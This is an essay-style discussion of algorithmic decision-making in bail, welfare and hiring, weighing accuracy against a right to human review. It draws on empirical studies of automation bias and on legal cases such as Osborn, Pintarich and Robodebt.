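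Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and 15% of those released missed a court date. The program predicted that, among the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest, 63% would miss a court date if released. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56% of those released missed a court date.

The program was hard to evaluate because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. A judge may have jailed a man because he shouted in the courtroom that he would never come back. His record does not show this, so released defendants with similar records are a poor guide to what he would have done. Relying on them would make a program that recommended releasing him look better than it was.

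Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using the differences between judges. Cases went to whichever judge was on duty, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, since they knew how those people had behaved, and asked which of them a stricter judge should also have jailed. The stricter judges had jailed 13 more defendants in every hundred, which reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with about 6 more in every hundred. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because it never releases anyone whom the lenient judges had jailed.

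To estimate what would happen if the program ranked everyone, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. On that assumption, using the program could have reduced missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by 41.9% without increasing missed dates. Judges jailed about 264 of every 1,000 defendants, and the second option would have lowered that to about 153. The gains remained large under much more pessimistic assumptions, and could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities in jailing.

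The researchers also trained a second program to predict what the judges themselves would decide, using only the records. It did better than the judges. Whatever the judges had noticed in the courtroom, such as a defendant's clothes or manner, had on balance made their decisions worse, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that judges need to see the person.

Kleinberg and colleagues expected judges to use programs as aids in bail decisions, and did not conclude that programs should make those decisions. They had picked bail because judges were legally required to decide a single question, and the answer could be checked against later events. Sentencing also depends on matters such as remorse and deterrence, so they warned that better forecasts of reoffending would not by themselves improve sentences.

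### Newer comparisons

The arrests in that study and much of the technology are now more than a decade old. Language models have since done well on some legal tasks, including the choice between Kansas and Nebraska law in the car accident case. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (2025) reports that machine learning predicts reoffending better than conventional risk assessments. It also reports that Pennsylvania's parole authorities reduced both violent and non-violent crime with the help of a forecasting tool, but that a tool at a New York prison led to wrongful denials of parole.

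Some widely used tools have been mediocre. *Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS, with more than 130 variables, predicted no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. However, a 2020 study by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found that untrained people predicted about as well as the program when they saw only a few facts about each defendant and learned at once whether they had guessed right, but did worse under conditions closer to those in which judges work.

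In a 2025 experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel had either a recruiter or an AI voice agent interview each applicant, and human recruiters then decided whom to hire. The AI's interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after a month. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. This counts against the idea that people always want to deal with a human, although these applicants knew that the AI would not make the hiring decision.

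### The price of 4,000 mistakes

Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and its officials would get 10% of them wrong while a program would get 6% wrong. If the agency has officials decide the claims, it will make 4,000 more wrong decisions a year than if it used the program.

Who bears those mistakes depends on what kind they are. If 80,000 of the claimants are eligible, the same totals could come about in very different ways:

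| Who decides | Eligible people refused | Ineligible people paid | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Program set to protect claimants | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Program set to save money | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |

Keeping the officials instead of using the program that protects claimants means that 3,000 more eligible people are denied their benefit and taxpayers fund 1,000 more wrongful payments. If the alternative is the program that saves money, 1,000 fewer eligible people are denied it when the officials stay. The officials' extra mistakes are then all wrongful payments, so human decisions are much easier to defend.

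An eligible claimant runs a 5% risk of a wrongful refusal if an official decides and a 1.25% risk if the protective program does. A human decision must therefore be worth an extra risk of nearly 4 in 100 of losing the benefit. Some people might accept this, just as participants in the study of faster welfare decisions gave up some accuracy to save a few weeks. But the agency would be choosing for everyone, including the 3,000 people who would lose their benefit as a result. Many of them would say that being treated as a cheat for no reason had damaged their dignity more than any program could.

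The agency could let each claimant choose the decision-maker. That would respect people who feel strongly either way, but ineligible claimants would probably choose whichever was easier to fool.

A better reply is that most of these decisions do not need a human. The arguments from dignity and answerability are strong when a decision condemns someone, but weak when it only compares an income with a limit. If 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions involve an accusation of fraud, and the error rates are the same in those cases, having officials decide only those would lead to 80 extra mistakes instead of 4,000. The agency could also use some of what it saves on the other 98,000 cases to give those officials more time, which might remove the difference in accuracy. If the difference remained, defenders of the right to a human decision would still owe an explanation to the honest people among the 80.

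### What counts as a mistake

We can say that officials err in 10% of cases only if we know the right answers. Those are fairly clear in the bail study, where a defendant either came to court or did not, and in cases where the law sets an income limit and the agency has complete wage records.

Accuracy is harder to judge when a program predicts fraud. An agency usually learns whether someone cheated only if it investigates, just as the courts learned how defendants behaved only if judges released them. If Maria's city has mostly investigated people who move often, its records will show more fraud among them than among other claimants who cheat at the same rate. A program trained and tested on those records could appear more accurate than officials while reproducing the officials' suspicions.

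Susienka makes the broader point that accuracy is only one of the goals a designer can choose. A bank may care less about judging every applicant correctly than about avoiding bad loans, so it designs a system that turns away some people who would have repaid. The bank accepts these refusals and considers the system a success, even though the refusals are mistakes from the applicants' point of view.

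This weakens the objection from accuracy but does not defeat it, because officials have targets too. A caseworker whose manager counts closed files may refuse a claim rather than ask for another document. A fair comparison would judge the program and officials as they actually work by a standard that claimants would also accept.

### The same mistake everywhere

Average error rates also don't show how often errors fall on the same person. Suppose 100,000 qualified people each apply to the same three firms. If each firm has its own recruiter who wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and the recruiters' mistakes are unrelated, there are 30,000 wrongful rejections, but only about 100 people are rejected by all three firms. If the firms all use the same program, which wrongly rejects 6%, there are only 18,000 wrongful rejections, but 6,000 people are rejected by all three firms.

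Similar flaws in different programs can have much the same effect. In a 2023 blueprint for regulating software that manages workers, the Oxford legal scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl and four colleagues warn that the same people may repeatedly suffer the same harm. They regard individual rights to contest decisions as a necessary check on this. The blueprint accompanies *Should we ban automated decisions?* (Adams-Prassl, 2025).

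Human mistakes are not fully independent either. If all three recruiters distrust foreign surnames, all three may reject a qualified applicant with such a name. The figure of 100 is therefore too low, though in most fields the true number is probably still far below 6,000. Variation among humans also does harm, as the disability judges show, since a claimant's income should not depend on which judge is free.

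A mistake that a program repeats is easier to find and correct for everyone at once, if someone is looking for it. Correcting it helps later applicants more than it helps a man whom every employer in his town has turned down this year. The problem is also worse for jobs and loans than for Maria's benefit, because she has only one housing office and could not have tried another even if humans had made all the decisions.

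### When the machine is better

Susienka's argument is meant to hold even if human experts agree with everything a machine decides. If the machine and the judge are equally accurate, a defendant loses nothing by insisting on the judge, so even a small gain in respect is reason enough. But if the machine is more accurate, someone has to decide how many more wrongful sentences to accept for the sake of respect, and her argument provides no way to decide this. She would let public debate settle which decisions must stay with humans.

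A judge who respects a defendant takes seriously what prison would mean for him, so she will want very much to avoid sending him there by mistake. If a program could show her that she was about to do so, she would fail to respect him if she refused to look. The concern for him that requires her to decide the case herself also gives her a reason to use the best evidence available, even when it comes from a machine.

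Suppose the judge still disagrees with the program and knows that, when they differ, she is wrong more often. She could defer, but then she would announce a sentence she does not believe in. Or she could follow her own judgment and accept that more defendants will suffer from her mistakes. When the program is more lenient, she should probably defer, because showing a defendant mercy she does not feel wrongs him much less than jailing him needlessly. When it is harsher, she has good reason not to condemn a man she believes is innocent, whatever the program's record. This rule would let some guilty people go, as criminal courts already do when they demand proof beyond reasonable doubt.

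The claim to have a human make the decision does not outweigh accuracy in every case. A social worker who wrongly leaves a child with violent parents harms someone who has no say in the decision. If a program were clearly better at recognising such danger, the child's safety would outweigh the parents' claim to a human decision.

### Before, after and above the loop

Some European lawyers have also lost faith in the right. In *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), Adams-Prassl reviews the reasons given for it, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts". He would instead protect human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop in which the decision is made.

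In Adams-Prassl's 2025 outline, the people a system will affect help to shape it before the loop and can challenge individual decisions after the loop. Above the loop, someone regularly reviews the effects of the system as a whole. In Maria's city, tenants could have told the designers that landlords were selling their buildings. Maria could ask an official to explain the stop and reverse it. Auditors could check every year how many honest people had lost their benefit.

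These measures answer much of the objection from accuracy. The tenants and auditors would improve the program for all 1,000 people with Maria's score, including those who never complain.

Adams-Prassl would still have humans make some decisions. He objects to a single rule for fields as different as consumer finance and health care, because it will be either too vague to apply consistently or too detailed to make sense everywhere. He prefers bans on automating particular decisions. The 2023 blueprint would require a human to decide on dismissals, which it describes as uniquely harmful. It argues that officials are more likely to make such decisions properly if the law rarely requires them to. This is close to the narrow right, under which the benefits agency would make 80 extra mistakes instead of 4,000. His criticism therefore counts more against a general right than against one limited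 to decisions that condemn people.

Whether his proposal would be enough for Maria depends on when the human after the loop gets involved. If her payment stops first, the review is only an appeal, which may come too late for her rent, and until then nobody believes the office's accusation. If the payment continues until an official considers her reply and decides the case, she in effect gets a human decision, as long as the official does more than confirm the score.

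## How well human review works in practice

Whether an official does more than confirm Maria's score depends largely on how the office sets up the job. To give Maria a real hearing and to answer for the decision, the official needs time, information beyond the score, and authority to restore the payment without being penalized for it. Without these, the official may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a decision they had little control over.

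Suppose the office sends one official 400 stops to review in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, she has 72 seconds for each. She doesn't have time to read a two-page letter, which takes at least two minutes, so she can check that the name matches the file and that the score is above 0.65, but not whether Maria cheated.

Clyde (2021) concludes in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that human review can never keep up with automation. An agency with enough staff to justify every decision as their own would not have needed the program. This is a good objection to reviewing every decision. If the benefits agency with 100,000 decisions a year spent 45 minutes on each, it would need 75,000 hours, the work of about 47 full-time officials. Reviewing only the 2,000 accusations of fraud would take 1,500 hours, about one official's working year.

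The penalties reviewers face are harder to see than their workloads. An official who restores payments to a claimant who cheated will have to explain why she ignored a score of 0.70, but if she confirms the stop on an honest claimant's payments, she can blame the score. The economist Alex Albright found signs of similar reasoning among bail judges in Kentucky, who received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions had not. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge.

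Public attention does not necessarily improve human review. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to normal. The number of defendants who misbehaved while on release changed little.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

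Automation bias can make people miss a problem that the machine did not report, or follow the machine's advice against better evidence. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both errors in a flight simulation study published in 1999. When an automated aid failed to report an event, students using the aid were more likely to miss it than students who had only the instruments. Many students with the aid also followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

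In June 2017 the risk tool that American immigration officers used in detention decisions stopped recommending release. It then advised detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override it. They may have trusted the tool too much or understood what their superiors wanted.

In the first of three Dutch experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023, 605 people judged teachers and saw a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction they thought came from an algorithm than one they thought came from a human expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore found no evidence of automation bias, though people may still defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

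The second experiment, with 904 people, confirmed this result. It also found that participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Again, it made no difference whether an algorithm or an expert had made the prediction. An official who did the same might accept a score of 0.70 for a claimant with a foreign surname but look for an innocent explanation when the claimant reminds her of a neighbour. Her record would look like careful review because she sometimes overrides the program.

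The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, officials can learn to avoid selective adherence, but it is not known how long the effect lasts.

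*‘Just like I thought’* reports that, in an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed the system's advice when it agreed with their professional intuition, and that explaining the advice had no effect on their trust. Officers like these may well reject a program's bad advice, but a fair program will do little to correct their prejudices.

### The European Commission's experiment

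*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission, directly tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the people they chose had done well.

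A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" program that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one. The fair program reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because people followed their own preferences instead of its advice. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override a program. In its summary of the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent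 discrimination and may perpetuate it.

The payment scheme may explain part of this result. The discriminatory programs were more accurate on the researchers' data (about 92%, against 85% for the fair ones), so people who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow them. But many real employers create the same conflict when they reward recruiters for results and also expect them to reject discriminatory advice.

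### When judges overrule the program

Reviewers can also override a program's advice too often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges saw two risk scores, along with a recommendation and a report on the defendant, and they often overrode the recommendation.

A judge may override a program simply because she wants to release more people than it recommends, which doesn't show how skilled she is. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the program at that judge's own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the program had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Some of those defendants had been jailed, so the researchers used differences between judges to estimate how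 those defendants would have behaved if released, as the New York bail study did.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the program, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by deciding at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the program about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the facts the program used. They differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A real review therefore requires information beyond the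 score, but that information makes some reviewers worse.

Officials in other fields have done better. In 2020 De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could compare the score with the caller's report and the family's records, which Maria's reviewer cannot do in 72 seconds.

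### What a person adds to an AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the usual spread of the results.

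People with an AI did much better than people without one (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The result depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

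| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

These results weaken the case for human review mainly as a way to catch errors. Reviewers made decisions worse when the program was better than they were at the task, and this will be true of more tasks as programs improve. However, the results varied widely, and most came from artificial tasks and older systems. The studies also measured only performance, not whether the people affected were heard or whether anyone took responsibility for the decision.

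### Oversight rules that protect bad systems

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, argued in 2022 that requirements for human oversight can do harm. He had surveyed 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that these policies expect.
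3. The condition therefore leaves most of the risk in place.
4. It nevertheless makes the algorithm seem safe, and gives agencies and vendors someone else to blame when it fails.
5. So the condition helps governments adopt algorithms that they should have rejected or redesigned.

Maria's city would illustrate this if it answered complaints by hiring the official with 400 files a day. Councillors could then tell residents that a human reviews every stop, and nobody would have a reason to ask again whether two changes of address are evidence of fraud.

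The second premise is too strong as a general claim, since the Allegheny call workers noticed when something was wrong. The conclusion also depends on what governments would do without the condition. If they would use the same algorithm with no reviewer, even weak oversight might save a few people. Green's remedy does not depend on what governments would do. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit both for public approval before using the algorithm.

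*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a related mistake called the MABA-MABA trap. The name comes from lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", which engineers have used to divide work since the 1950s. Lawmakers fall into the trap when they notice that programs handle something badly, such as unusual cases, and add a person because people are supposed to handle it well. But the person's abilities change once she works with the program. A caseworker who is good at spotting unusual cases may stop looking for them after confirming hundreds of the program's correct decisions in a row.

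Crootof and colleagues also point out that lawmakers rarely say what the human reviewer is supposed to do. The role might be to correct errors, give reasons, protect the dignity of the people concerned, take responsibility or simply slow the process down. These roles can conflict. An official who is supposed to correct errors may need to see the score and know how often it is wrong, but one who is supposed to hear Maria might do better to talk to her before seeing it. They want the law to specify the role and then regulate the whole system of people and machines, as it does for railways and nuclear reactors.

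### Redesigning the reviewer's job

One way to redesign the job is to have the official reach her own conclusion before she sees the program's. Medical research offers some support for this. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI systems made different errors, which tended to cancel out.

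Suppose that in the 2,000 fraud cases the official errs 10% of the time and the program 6%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 296 cases, which a second official can decide. They will both be wrong in only 12, whereas the program alone would make 120 mistakes. In practice they will share more mistakes than that, especially if both treat frequent moves as a sign of fraud.

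*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to handle uncertain predictions. An office can withhold them from the official or show them with a yellow warning flag. Both methods measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes-or-no prediction is 0 when one answer has a probability of 1, and 1 when both answers are equally likely. Maria's score of 0.70 has an entropy of 0.88, so an office that set its limit at 0.8 would treat her case as uncertain.

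Sargeant and colleagues prefer, on legal grounds, flagging uncertain predictions to withholding them. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are rare in a program's data, so withholding them would more often send members of those groups to human review, which is slower and less consistent. They admit that nobody yet knows whether flags lead to better decisions.

In fraud cases, withholding the score forces the official to make up her own mind, an advantage the comparison leaves out. The city could avoid treating groups differently by withholding it from all of these cases. But if the official receives only files that the program has marked, she knows that about 70% of people like Maria have cheated, and she may stop looking for those who haven't. The office could mix in ordinary files and some with known mistakes to see whether she notices. Airports already test screeners this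 way by projecting images of weapons onto scans of harmless bags.

Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled judges and limiting the discretion of others who do not improve. That may make sense for bail forecasts. In Maria's case, an official who is not allowed to depart from the score decides nothing, so the city would have to train the official or assign someone else.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

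Another approach is to start with strict oversight and relax it as the program performs well. In *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Bruce (2026) reported in October that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, covering 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician checks a sample once a week. The pilot ends in October 2027.

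The first stage can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a dangerous choice once in 1,000 prescriptions, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. That figure would be more convincing if the clinicians had chosen a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, because people readily follow advice.

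Physicians may not be the ones who decide when oversight is loosened. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that reviewers would then sample about 10%. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. By October the state had added three more pilots, including the one for acne.

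Staged oversight still seems reasonable for acne creams, because a prescription doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing and a physician who reviews it the next day can usually correct a mistake before it does much harm. Maria's city could not loosen its oversight of fraud accusations in the same way. In the second stage, her payment would stop before anyone read her letter. In the third, if the office sampled one case in 20, no human would ever consider the other 19, although the councillors might learn from the sample that the program was getting worse.

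## Natural justice and due process applied to algorithms

If Maria's city stopped her payment before anyone read her letter, she could ask a court to overturn the decision. Judges in common-law countries have long set rules for how officials treat the people they decide about, and they now apply those rules to software. A court may object to a program on grounds of dignity, but also because it made errors, nobody could inspect it, or no law allowed officials to use it. The ground matters to Maria because the city could answer any of the last three objections by correcting the errors, opening the program to inspection or getting the law changed, and still decide her case without a human.

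### The two rules of natural justice

The first rule requires officials to hear people before deciding against them. In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), a London board pulled down a half-built house because the builder had not given notice before starting work. The statute allowed the demolition and had no provision for a hearing, but the judges held that the common law required one. One of them repeated an older judge's remark that even God let Adam defend himself before sentencing him. A hearing might have been useful, since the builder claimed to have sent the notice.

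The second rule bars people from judging a case in which they have a stake. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside rulings that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had made in favour of a canal company, because he owned shares in it, although nobody believed that the shares had influenced him. The people who make or sell a program may also have a stake in its results. If Maria's city paid the program's supplier a share of every benefit the program stopped, the supplier would profit from a low threshold. A court could find that arrangement biased even if the scores were calibrated.

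A hearing can take place on paper, but secrecy can make it useless. The Australian barrister Hogan-Doran notes in *Computer says "no"* that people rarely learn the full basis of an algorithmic decision, because the algorithm, its inputs or how officials use it may be secret.

### Discretion and equity

When a law says that an official "may" do something, English judges do not let her commit herself to a rule she will never depart from. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), a company had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the Board refused it a grant under its rule against paying for items that cost less than £25. The House of Lords allowed the rule because the Board had listened to the company's objections. Lord Reid said that officials may have such rules as long as they are willing to hear anyone with something new to say.

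If the law says that Maria's city may suspend a payment when it suspects fraud, the city has discretion. A program that suspends everyone with a risk score above 0.65 probably restricts that discretion unlawfully, unless someone is willing to make exceptions. This problem does not arise when the law says that the city must end a benefit once income passes a limit, because the city has no discretion to restrict. Australia recently had a case where the law gave officials discretion. Parliament changed the law in 2022 so that officials would consider jobseekers' circumstances before cancelling their payments, but the software went on cancelling them automatically. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully.

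Equity is an older remedy for rigid rules. Aristotle argued that laws must be general, that no general law fits every case, and that someone must therefore correct the law where its generality leads to error. In England this became the work of the Lord Chancellor's court. Under the common law, a man who borrowed money against his land and missed the repayment date by a day could lose the land. The Chancellor would return it if he paid what he owed. Critics complained that the results depended on who was Chancellor, and the seventeenth-century lawyer John Selden compared this to using each Chancellor's foot as the unit of length. American disability rulings have the same problem today, since some judges grant nearly every claim and others almost none.

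Equity gives Maria a reason to ask for an exception if, for instance, she missed a deadline because her landlord was evicting her. It does not settle whether a person or a machine should grant the exception, since a language model might recognise good excuses more consistently than a series of Chancellors.

### Dignity in the Osborn case

James Reilly was serving a life sentence for robbery when the Parole Board decided, from written documents alone, not to release him or recommend moving him to an open prison. His file recorded an attempted assault on staff, damage to prison property and possession of a knife. His solicitors said that he had flicked a sock towards an officer, that a bed sheet had been torn, and that he had taken the knife from another prisoner to prevent trouble. The Board refused him an oral hearing because it thought he still needed to work on his behaviour, whatever the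 explanations.

In *R (Osborn) v Parole Board* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the Board had treated three prisoners unfairly. Lord Reed gave three reasons for fair hearings: they lead to better decisions, show respect for people, and help to keep officials within the law. Lord Hoffmann had earlier said that a hearing avoids a sense of injustice, and Lord Reed explained that feeling in terms of dignity. Quoting Waldron, he said that the law should respect people as "beings capable of explaining themselves", so applying it to them is unlike dealing with a rabid animal or a dilapidated house.

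By the time of this judgment, the Board had given Reilly a hearing and refused to release him, but the Supreme Court still found the earlier procedure unfair. Dignity was therefore a ground of the decision, though not the only one, since the disputed facts in the file might also have misled the Board.

Lord Reed limited the right to be heard to people who have something relevant to say. This limit is hard to reconcile with the story of Adam, which he also repeated, because God already knew everything Adam could tell him. But prisoners do not have to show that they would probably succeed at a hearing, since they may need the hearing to show it. An accused claimant like Maria would usually have something relevant to say, but someone who admits that her income is over a fixed limit might not.

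The court also held that the Board must not favour the official risk assessment over the prisoner's own case. The Board had gone wrong partly because it treated requests for a hearing as appeals, and so assumed that its paper decisions were correct. A city that stopped Maria's payment and then asked her to prove the program wrong would make the same mistake.

In *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023), Lord Sales, a judge of the same court, draws a limit that matches the earlier example of speed cameras. He doubts that photographing a number plate and sending a parking fine offends anyone's dignity, at least if the driver can challenge the fine and offer special reasons. He adds that judges and academics have yet to work out what dignity requires of the design of automated systems.

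### Legal power to use a computer

Most British disputes about automation have depended on other grounds. In *Khan Properties* (2017), a tax tribunal considered a £100 penalty that a computer had issued for a late return. The law required an officer to decide on such penalties, so the tribunal held that the computer could not. Sales notes that social security law had long allowed decisions by a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The taxpayer's objection was about legal authority, and Parliament removed it in 2020 with one section of a statute that gave the tax authority a similar power.

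In a 2021 case that Sales describes, a taxpayer had entered a loss in the white space on a tax form instead of the box that the authority wanted. The authority accused him of a deliberate inaccuracy, arguing that its computer read each box separately and could not use one part of the form to interpret another. The Supreme Court objected that this reading was an error, because a document in English does not change its meaning when a computer reads it.

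In *Bridges* (2020), about police use of facial recognition in South Wales, the Court of Appeal found that the police had not checked the software for racial bias and that the developer's trade secrets did not excuse this. It also found that officers had too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. Giving officers more discretion would have made that problem worse. Although Parliament relaxed the data protection rules on automated decisions in 2025, British public bodies must still follow the common-law rules of natural justice.

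### The tax letter that nobody had decided to send

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official named Ian Celantano spoke to both men and typed some details into a computer template. The resulting letter included thanks for Pintarich's promise to pay and an agreement to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a sum that included estimated interest. Celantano had not read the letter. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office then told him he still owed most of the interest.

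In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the tax office's letter naturally read as saying that the payment would clear Pintarich's whole debt. But two of them ruled for the tax office. They held that an official makes a decision only if he first reaches a conclusion in his own mind and then expresses it. Celantano, the tax official, had considered when Pintarich should pay, but had reached no conclusion about cancelling the interest, which he wrongly believed he had no authority to do. Under the majority's test, therefore, nobody had decided to cancel the interest, despite what the letter said.

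Justice Kerr disagreed. He reasoned that if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed a mistyped version without checking it, the office could not have disowned it. Kerr also thought that the legal meaning of "decision" had to keep up with automation, because departments already used computers to make decisions in bulk. He doubted the majority's view that this kind of unfairness would rarely occur. According to The Tax Institute (2018), the High Court refused to hear a further appeal that October.

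In this case the majority's rule helped the state and hurt the citizen, even though it sounds like a right to a human decision. Nobody at Maria's office reached any conclusion about her, so under this rule she could argue that nobody had decided to stop her benefit. But people usually ask courts to review decisions, and the office could use the same reasoning to argue that there was nothing to review. Kerr's approach serves her better because it treats the letter as a decision that a court can overturn for unfairness.

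Some Australian statutes treat a computer's output as the decision of a minister or official. Hogan-Doran reports that the judge Melissa Perry has asked who really decides in such cases, and that she thinks the authority to use a computer should be "transparent and express". Such a statute settles who is legally responsible, but it cannot ensure that the minister thinks about anyone's case. The court in *Pintarich* based its ruling on what counts as a legal decision, not on respect for Pintarich.

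### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, soon nicknamed Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. The system, which Vredenburgh uses as an example, spread people's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing while on a benefit. The tax office records $13,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and treats her as having earned $500 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no income.

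The false debt follows from the benefit's income test. The real rates were different, but if the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100, an income of $500 would reduce it to $400. The system calculates that she was overpaid $200 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes $2,600. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, and the earnings of people who need benefits often vary.

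The government did invite people to explain the difference between the two sets of figures. If they did not, it treated the averaged figure as correct and demanded the money. Some debts went back to the financial year 2010–11, so people had to find old payslips to disprove an accusation the government had no real evidence for.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. During the case, the government admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on income averaging. It cancelled them, promised refunds and paid a further A$112 million. Many people told the court they were hurt by being wrongly branded "welfare cheats", and some described suicides they blamed on the debts.

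The letters lacked legal authority because they relied on average earnings, which do not show what a person earned in each fortnight, and the statute based benefits on fortnightly earnings. No court found that automation in itself had wronged anyone. A clerk with a calculator could have broken the same law by sending the same letters. Automation still mattered in one respect, because no department could have accused so many people on such thin evidence by hand.

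A royal commission, a powerful type of public inquiry, reported in 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Government lawyers had expressed doubts about averaging as early as 2014, and a minute to ministers in February 2015 pointed out that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal to cabinet stated that no new legislation would be needed and did not mention averaging.

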